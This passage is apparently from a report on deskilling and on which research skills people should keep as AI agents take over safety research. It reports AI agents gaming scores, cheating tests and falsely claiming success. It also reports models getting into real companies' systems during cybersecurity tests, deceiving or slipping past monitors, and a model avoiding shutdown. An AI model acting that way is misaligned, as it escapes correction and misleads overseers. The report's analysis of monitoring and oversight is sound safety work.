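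A later trial in Norway found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
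| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last periods has a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average.

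The studies may disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. This fits the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favour, that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors became less attentive but kept the skill, which seems likely, since three months is a short time for people with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise a polyp. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

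There is little other evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on deskilling among clinicians, the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year, single-centre study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline, although the research team included developers of the tool. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In a published reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers reasonably called it hypothesis-generating.

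### Pilots without their computers

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter on a real flight.

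The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. With the autopilot off, and without the display that shows how to steer, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses on the way to the airport, though only two of them said they practised flying this way at least sometimes. They were less steady when busy. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, flying by hand with the steering display on, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

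They did much worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires. Without the navigation computer, a pilot has to keep track of the aircraft's position and work out what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where to break off the landing, and three went below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

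The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of failures. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't show directly that they had lost anything. They had also practised the two kinds of skill unequally, since eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but none practised navigating without the computer. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer avoids this problem. The researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had mostly survived, while their memory for procedures and other cognitive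 skills had deteriorated significantly.

Manual control also fades, at least in its precision. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument landing by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul routes, but the result strongly suggests that even well-learned manual skills do not last indefinitely.

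Very little in safety research resembles hand control. Typing code in a familiar language may come closest. Tracking what an experiment is doing and working out why a result looks odd are more like the tasks the pilots did badly. Accountants are a closer comparison. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

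### Whether expertise still matters when an agent writes the code

Losing a skill does little harm if the skill no longer affects the result. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, novices succeeded about half as often as other users, which suggests that expertise still affects results. The relative gap was wider in sessions that ran into trouble, where 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. These figures compare people doing similar work of similar estimated value in the same month, so they don't merely reflect experts choosing easier tasks.

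The ratings measured expertise at the task, not skill at programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. A background in software made much less difference than expertise at the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

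This is fairly good news for a researcher who worries about forgetting how to write code. But people in different jobs bring different tasks, so similar success rates don't show that they are equally able. A session could also count as a verified success because the tests passed, or because the user saved the code or said it worked. The deception probe that had learned prompt length would easily count as one, so the analysis can't show which skills a person needs to catch that kind of mistake.

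It also doesn't follow individuals over time to see whether their expertise fades. However, between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A better tool should reduce this work, but the reduction also means people get less practice, as Bainbridge described.

Anthropic sells the agent, and its customers will welcome the finding that their expertise still matters. Anthropic also used its own model to rate both the users' expertise and their success. The company has published results less favorable to its products, including the trial in which programmers with an AI assistant learned less about Trio. Still, an outside group should repeat the analysis, preferably with people judging whether the finished work was correct.

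### What laboratory staff say about their own skills

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Survey respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

Many said their skills had become broader. Engineers who used to avoid databases or user interfaces now worked on them, and researchers built their own visualisations. Some also worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", something a talented junior might suggest and only an experienced person would recognise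 as a problem. Others used Claude mainly for familiar work, where they could check what it did.

These worries are common outside Anthropic too. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* reports complaints from developers on internet forums who feel they are losing their abilities, though people who post complaints are not a typical sample.

None of this measures skill. People often misjudge how much they have learned, as the Turkish pupils with the open chatbot did, and they may be no better at judging what they have forgotten. Anthropic's staff were also answering their employer's questions about its own product, which would tend to make their answers more favourable, so the worries they did express deserve some weight. The survey dates from August 2025, when agents did much less of the work. Anthropic would learn more from giving the same people a short debugging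 test without Claude every year than from another round of interviews.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed calling much of this "skill reallocation" rather than deskilling. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might take more care to examine the whole bowel, or to judge which growths matter. They compare this to the effects of calculators and autopilots. Satellite navigation is another example. Few people seem to mind that it has made them worse at finding their own way.

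A skill is probably safe to lose if the tool is nearly always available and people can judge the result without the skill. A driver who relies on a navigation app can still tell whether they have arrived, and a researcher who has forgotten the commands of a plotting library can still see that a graph has the wrong axes. But a researcher who has forgotten how datasets mislead probes can't tell when a probe's score of 97% is misleading. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, raise a similar concern about colonoscopy, that doctors who wait for the tool's markings may miss the lesions it fails to mark.

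The argument also assumes that people use the time they save well. Airlines expect pilots to use that time to follow the progress of the flight. Casner and colleagues asked their pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the steering display. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), although a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence.

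People sometimes make good use of the time a tool saves them. Bainbridge cites a 1981 experiment by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning in more depth during an emergency with the aircraft when the autopilot was flying. They reported planning in less depth during abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot was presumably handling. A researcher who delegates the code in order to think harder about the dataset may therefore become better at judging datasets, but one who also delegates the thinking about the dataset probably won't.

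### Regular practice without the tool

Several of these researchers recommend that people regularly work without the tool. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and to track doctors' results separately with and without it. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis.

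None of these studies tested whether practice preserves skill by assigning some people to practise and others not to. The best support is indirect: recent practice is linked to precise flying, and cognitive skills decline after four months without flying. American aviation rules already treat kinds of skill differently. As Casner and colleagues describe them, a pilot can still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Nobody knows how long a researcher can go without diagnosing failed experiments before losing that skill.

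Half a day a month is between 2% and 3% of a researcher's working time. Even if the evidence is not strong, that seems worth spending to protect the ability to find a mistake that could affect a decision about releasing a model. The results would also show whether the researcher was getting worse.

What people practise probably matters more than how often. In the simulator, pilots who had at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can train for each unknown fault, and advised teaching general strategies using faults that only the trainer knows about. A safety researcher is therefore likely to gain more from an afternoon spent looking, without an agent, for the flaw in a stranger's experiment than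 from one spent retyping a training loop.

### People who never had the skill

The evidence for regular practice comes from studies of people who had already mastered the skill. The Polish doctors had done thousands of colonoscopies before they saw the AI tool, and the pilots had all trained thoroughly in flying and navigating without computers. Casner and colleagues say their advice assumes this initial mastery, and that a change in pilot training could invalidate their findings. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Newcomers to AI safety are in the same position as those later generations, and studies of experienced people can't show which skills they will lack.

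One study followed beginners, and its result is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with an AI tool to three who had learned without one. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually careful ones could account for the difference.

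The trainees also did most of the work themselves. Each performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, steering the instrument and examining the bowel while the tool drew boxes around possible polyps. The boxes gave them constant hints about what to look for. A newcomer whose agent builds the dataset, trains the probe and explains the score gets far less practice than these trainees did.

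## How supervising a model differs from using a calculator

Calculators, algebra software and autopilots do narrow jobs and nearly always do them correctly. An agent that runs an experiment has a much less defined job. Its user describes the result they want, the agent makes dozens of choices to produce it, and some of its mistakes look like good work. These differences affect how far evidence about the older tools applies to safety research. Some give newcomers more reason to do a task by hand, and others give them less.

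### Loose requests

Typing 6,766 ÷ 12 into a calculator specifies the task completely. Someone who asks an agent to "test whether this probe detects deception" leaves the agent to choose the prompts, the definition of deception, the number of examples and the threshold. Each choice can change the score, and the agent may report only a few of them.

Even tasks that sound precise require such choices. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent looks for situations that make a model misbehave. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. The four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

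This makes experience designing an experiment by hand more valuable. People can only question a choice if they know someone had to make it, and building one dataset from scratch is a good way to learn which choices exist. A trainee might also learn them by asking the agent to list its choices or by getting a list from an experienced colleague, but nobody has compared the three methods. Once the choices are written down, delegating the code that implements them is much more like using a calculator, and a newcomer probably loses less by doing so.

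### Plausible errors

When a calculator shows a wrong answer, the user has usually pressed a wrong key, and the answer is often far off. People still miss many wrong answers, as the faulty-calculator experiment showed. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot, partly because of how developers train models. If people reward output that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice.

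Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For instance, an agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal, might name the file scheming_test.py. The name may reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A supervisor looking for ordinary human mistakes might never check the file names.

Models sometimes report success when they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from spring 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates, because newer models have replaced both and most real tasks are possible. They are still a good reason not to treat an agent's confident summary as evidence that it succeeded.

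When errors are plausible, the ability to predict a result and trace a strange one to its cause is more valuable. Practice doing the work by hand probably helps with both, but it helps less with mistakes like the file name. A researcher who has written a hundred tests by hand has never made that mistake and may not think to look for it. Supervisors therefore also need practice reading what agents produce, which they can't get by working without agents.

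### New versions every few months

A researcher's knowledge of a model's weaknesses may be out of date by the next release, whereas a pupil who learned the quirks of a calculator in 1985 could rely on that knowledge for years. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to break into. That model's two successors broke in on every completed run.

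Researchers' habits change just as quickly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, known by the pseudonym roon, who thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Another, Daniel Selsam, says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Because models change quickly, trainees gain more from learning about experiments than from learning about a particular model. For instance, test examples from the same source as the training data will share its flaws whichever model writes the code. But rapid change also makes it less useful to practise any step that the next model will do reliably. A course built around the weak points of today's agents could be out of date before its first trainees finish.

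### When the tool is also the subject

Safety researchers regularly use Claude to study whether Claude is trustworthy, which nobody does with a calculator. In one experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 created data to train better behaviour into an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. If the model doing the research has the fault under study, the fault can affect the findings. For example, a model that overstates its successes might overstate how much it has reduced the same fault in another model.

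People can also make this mistake by taking a model's word for why it did something. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulated. Anthropic thought the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they regularly wrote this in their reasoning. It withdrew this explanation in September. Staff had edited the evidence in a transcript from one model, Claude Mythos 5, and rerun the model from that point. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets making "such strong claims about what Claude believed".

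To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to treat a model's stated reasons as more data and think of an experiment that could prove them wrong. Using a calculator requires neither skill, so the mathematics studies don't show how people learn them. Designing and interpreting a few such experiments without an agent seems a sensible way to start, because an agent from the same model family may accept the stated reasons as readily as its user does.

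### Two setup errors in cybersecurity tests

The tests in the Anthropic case, built by an outside company called Irregular, gave a model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve a piece of hidden information. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but their machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither knew about the connection until July 2026, although the earliest incident dates from January. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the isolation controls were not configured for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

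Anyone could have caught this error by logging in to the test machine before the first run and trying to open an outside web page. The attempt should have failed. This check takes little technical knowledge, but a person has to realise that a sentence in a prompt doesn't close a network connection, and suspect that two companies sharing a job may each assume the other has handled the work that falls between them. Anthropic lists other checks that might have helped, such as testing every route to the internet in advance, watching the logs as the tests ran and reading more of the transcripts.

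Someone who has built a sealed test environment by hand has had to decide which connections to allow, and would probably think to check them. Both companies employ people with that experience, and Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests for well over a year, but nobody used that skill here. This case therefore supports having a written checklist and a named person responsible for it more than it supports more hand practice.

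The search for incidents also had a gap. After OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its models on 21 July, Anthropic had agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three incidents. They missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and it contained a fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Comparing the list of transcripts searched with a list of all the tests Irregular had built might have exposed the gap earlier, and a supervisor can do this routine check without reading any transcripts.

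AISI's setup error is harder to catch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute built Zero Energy to test whether a model could find its own way into a well-designed network. The builders had planted no route for it to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. However, AISI disclosed that a setup mistake had given the models more initial access than it intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this extra access a head start.

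One connection attempt is enough to check whether a sealed test machine can reach the internet, because everyone agrees that it shouldn't. Extra permissions are harder to spot, because they look normal to anyone who doesn't know what the starting account was supposed to reach. To find them, an evaluator would have to log in with that account and compare its access with a written list of intended permissions. The people who designed the network know what they intended, but if an agent built it from a vague request, perhaps nobody does. Evaluators therefore have a stronger reason to specify a test environment themselves than to type in its settings.

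Disclosing the error also lets readers see that twelve successes from the wrong starting point don't show how often the model would succeed from the right one. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never got in. If it had the same extra access, the access alone did not make the test easy. A reader who wants to use the result should find out whether it had that access.

### Gamed scores in AI-run alignment research

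Chen and colleagues also ran the August study, in which agents worked on ten kinds of alignment failure and a model found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer. Some transcripts contained more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its alignment failure, and that was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

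Resubmitting is the easiest of these for a supervisor to overlook, because nothing is wrong with the code or with any single run. Suppose a method's true score is 20 and measurements vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. If the agent measures once, the reported score will average 20, but if it measures ten times and reports the best, the average rises to about 23.

Even an honest search inflates the winning score. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and if all 150 had a true score of 20, the best would still score about 25 by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores are too high for this reason. They also tested the winning methods with Petri, an automated audit that had not been used to choose them. A supervisor needs to know why this second test is necessary. A trainee could learn this in an afternoon by scoring one model ten times and recording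 the results, without knowing how to train a model.

Models, rather than people, found the 39 cheats. A monitoring model read every transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and then Claude Opus 4.8 examined each suspicious one in full. People could hardly have found the cheats by reading a few transcripts each. At a cheating rate of 2.4%, someone who reads ten transcripts at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one cheat, and would need to read about 120 to have a 95% chance.

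But 39 is only the number the monitor caught. To find out how many it missed, researchers would have to plant known errors or have people read a random sample of the transcripts it had passed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines the same weakness in research tasks where the agent can read and modify the program that scores its work. Cheating there often takes several steps, so the study tests whether monitors can locate it as well as detect it. Otherwise, a supervisor would have to search a very long transcript to find it.

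The study also gives some reason to delegate more. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents because they could try repeatedly, while each researcher's idea got one attempt. But in another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. So if a good benchmark exists, practice at inventing training methods may be worth less than newcomers expect. People still had to choose the benchmarks, and improving the score on a benchmark could not have shown the agents that it measured the wrong thing.

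### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

Mathematics offers the clearest case of work that nobody needs to redo. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause contains three variables or their negations. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest large formulas, so no method can be dramatically better. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

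In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. Anyone who trusts Lean can rely on the proof without following it. Fortnow also reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which make it easier to see why the result is true.

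The reader still has to know what Lean checked. The formal statement must define 3-SAT in the usual way, let n be the number of variables, and count every step the algorithm takes on every formula. If a definition left out some steps, Lean could correctly approve a proof of a different, much less interesting theorem. Checking a page or two of definitions takes a sound knowledge of the subject, but far less work than checking the proof.

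The reader also has to know that the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, and so doesn't settle whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of n. The result also might not lead to fast software. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 1,000 variables it would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer can perform.

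A proof checker such as Lean makes hand work less necessary than a calculator does, because it guarantees the result and not just the arithmetic. It is also independent of the proof's author, so it rejects a proof with an invalid step however persuasive the proof sounds. Safety researchers can rarely use such a check, because nobody has a formal definition of deception that a program could test a probe against.

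### More code and no more reverts

Software companies have run something like a natural experiment in delegating more work to AI and reading less of what it produces. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

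| Measure | Before the request | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. This is good evidence that code doesn't have to get worse when people read less of it.

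He and colleagues interpret it cautiously, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Counting reverts misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the company had unusually good conditions for it. Many of the developers had presumably learned to program before agents could do it for them, so the study can't show what would happen at a company whose developers hadn't.

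The more important limit for safety research is that people revert a change only if they notice a problem. When a company ships a faulty change, a page fails to load or a customer complains, but a probe that has learned prompt length gives no such sign. A research group could have no reverts and still repeatedly publish misleading results. The study therefore supports delegating code whose faults soon become visible, such as a script that saves files or restarts crashed jobs, but it is little help in deciding who should design a dataset.

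### Models checking models

Agents already produce more than people can read, so the obvious answer is to have other models check their output. Chen and colleagues' monitor read all 1,601 transcripts, which no research team would have done. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon's view that researchers must have another copy of the model read the first one's output. If models check work more cheaply than people and miss fewer errors, requiring trainees to learn to check by hand could make research slower and less reliable.

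This argument is strong where an error leaves a trace that the checker knows to look for. It is weaker where the checker shares the author's blind spots. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 1% get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing and 10% get past. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the figure is

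0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

or 5.5%, which is more than five times what a team that assumed independence would expect. Bowkis and colleagues warn that models with the same weights, data and training are likely to make related errors. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both as the research agent and to confirm the cheating, so this concern applies to their count. A model from another developer would probably be more independent, though nobody should assume that it is fully so, since developers train on much of the same text.

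A checker can also accept a bad argument from the model it is checking. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the transcripts from its cybersecurity tests. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Human investigators had at first made much the same mistake in July, and they corrected it by running new experiments rather than by reading the same reasoning more carefully.

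Someone also has to decide what to ask the checker. Chen and colleagues' code monitor enforced three rules: no copying behaviour from the agent or another leading model, no using benchmark data, and no generating data with a larger model. A deception probe trained on prompts of unequal length breaks none of these rules, so a monitor asked only whether the agent followed them would correctly approve it. A person who didn't know that unequal prompt length is a problem would have no reason to ask the monitor anything else.

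People can judge a checker without rereading everything. They can give it work with seeded errors and count how many it finds, but they need to know which errors matter and how to produce convincing examples. They can also look at a sample of its verdicts. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89% of developers check whether the comments an AI tool leaves on code they are reviewing are valid. Its results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of having too much to read.

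People are not fully independent checkers either, because researchers share training, assumptions and hopes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that physicists widely accepted in the nineteenth century without supporting evidence. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may be less independent than a second model that reads the raw data.

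Bodkin and colleagues propose to test whether anyone still understands the work. An independent auditor would choose a finished piece of research and interview the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. Interviewees would need to understand thoroughly the design, what the code does and how the work proceeded, and to be familiar with the findings and their analysis. They would not need to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. If they failed, work on that project would stop until they had corrected the failure.

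The proposal sensibly asks people to understand the work without having done all of it themselves. In safety research, though, they should probably understand the analysis of results as thoroughly as the design. Someone could explain every line of the probe's code and still not notice that prompt length could account for its 97% score.

### Sorting research tasks by how easily others can check them

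The proof checker and the prompt-length probe are near opposite ends of a scale. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. To decide what to practise, it also helps to ask how much effort it takes to check each task and whether the check depends on the agent that did the work. The estimates of effort below are rough guesses.

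| Task | A check that doesn't rely on the agent | Cost | What a person must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker such as Lean | Minutes | The statement and its definitions |
| Sealing off a test machine | Trying to reach an outside address | Minutes | Which connections should fail |
| Writing code with known outputs | Tests that someone else wrote | Minutes to hours | What the code should do in unusual cases |
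| Raising a benchmark score | A fresh benchmark that the agent has never seen | Hours | Whether the benchmark measures the right thing |
| Building a deception dataset | Reading examples and trying simple baselines | Days | What else differs between the two labels |
| Explaining why a model acted as it did | Running it again with changed evidence | Days or weeks | What result would prove the explanation wrong |
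| Judging whether a model is safe to release | No direct check before release | Unknown | How the pieces of evidence depend on one another |

For tasks near the top of the table, checking a result takes different skills from producing it, and usually much easier ones. A person can test a network connection without knowing how to configure a firewall. For tasks near the bottom, checking and producing take nearly the same skills. To check a deception dataset, for example, a researcher has to look for accidental differences between honest and deceptive prompts, which is also most of the work of building a good one. Practice by hand is therefore likely to be most useful for the lower tasks, because someone who has never done them has no easier way of checking them. This is a prediction, since none of the trials of learning with AI compared tasks in this way.

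A supervisor using the table still has to make sure someone runs the easy checks, as the open internet connection showed. A delegated task can also belong in several rows, because an agent asked only for code may make some of the design choices too. Listing the choices before handing over the work would reveal this, and would take perhaps half an hour.

Release decisions are the hardest to place, because they can go wrong even when every study behind them is correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors arise when people add up evidence as if each piece were independent. Suppose that ten studies of equal quality all find a model honest, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, perhaps because all ten drew out deception with role-play prompts. Their average is then only as precise as that of

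10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent studies. An agent can do this calculation instantly, but someone has to supply the 0.5. Estimating it means knowing how the ten datasets were alike, and a person who has read only the ten summaries is unlikely to know.

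## How AI safety training programmes treat AI tools

Many newcomers to AI safety first decide what to delegate to AI during a training programme. Some programmes have people build models line by line, while others tell them to leave all the code to agents. This advice is based more on experience and argument than on trials, but the people who give it have watched many beginners.

### Building a transformer by hand

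ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a five-week bootcamp in London. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend a week on transformers, the design behind today's language models, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They then spend a week on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and a week on evaluations, before finishing with a project of their own. They do most exercises in pairs and can ask teaching assistants for help.

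One day's task is to build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. This includes the attention calculation, which lets a model use the rest of a text to interpret the current word. For the words (or parts of words) at positions i and j, the code computes a score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model derives from the two words. The code turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from the other positions into position i. Since the model is learning to predict the next word, the code also has to hide every position after i. A learner who forgets this gets a superb score in training, because the model can copy the answer, and then gets nonsense when the model has to write a text itself.

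Anyone who has made this mistake has seen a faulty setup produce an excellent number. An agent would almost certainly write the line correctly, and the learner might never find out what it was for. This is a good argument for ARENA's approach, and it is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's suggestion that people learn from errors they have to resolve. One participant said they "learned months of work in just a few hours" on the GPT-2 day. But a teacher can also explain the hidden positions in two minutes, and ARENA's reports don't compare people who built a transformer with people who studied a finished one.

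ARENA used to advise learners to do the exercises without GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as people type. Its founder, Callum McDougall, relaxed this advice in *New ARENA material* (February 2026). He wrote that some of the old reasoning still holds, but that he would generally lean towards having more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. This saves time, but beginners have to choose the exercises themselves and may not know which ones matter. For example, someone who has never forgotten to hide later words when implementing attention has no particular reason to choose the attention exercise.

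McDougall's new exercises are a better guide to what he considers worth doing. In one set, learners write code that traces how features inside a model influence one another before using a software library that does the same job. In another, they build a small version of the automated audit Petri before using the real one. Both sets follow Buchberger's order within a day or two.

Other exercises are about experiments that go wrong. In one, learners work out what happened inside a model when an attempt to steer it by changing its activations failed. In another, they study a model that took steps to avoid being shut down, and test whether its behaviour was misaligned or had a more ordinary explanation, such as confusion. McDougall thinks people wouldn't learn this kind of scepticism if they worked only from a paper and a coding agent. He argues that agents write decent first drafts but in later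 rounds of work may start changing the tests so that the code passes.

ARENA publishes its notebooks, so people also work through them alone. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) begins one such learner's log. One planned instalment is about two tools that produced opposite results for the same part of a model, and another is about a misleading perfect score. This learner apparently took the right lessons from the exercises. Others working alone could have an agent fill in every function, pass all the tests and learn very little without anyone noticing.

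### A month of basics with a model as tutor

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, mentors newcomers at MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations. In advice last updated in September 2025, he tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. He says that in that month they should code a simple transformer and understand a few core techniques, including linear probes, well enough to code them on a small model.

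Nanda's advice on AI tools depends on what a person is trying to learn. For exercises like ARENA's, he recommends using a chat model as a tutor but warns against pasting its code. For almost everything else, he thinks beginners who don't use models heavily are making a mistake. For example, they can explain a paper to a model in their own words and ask what they got wrong. Since models tend to flatter, he suggests telling the model that somebody else wrote the explanation.

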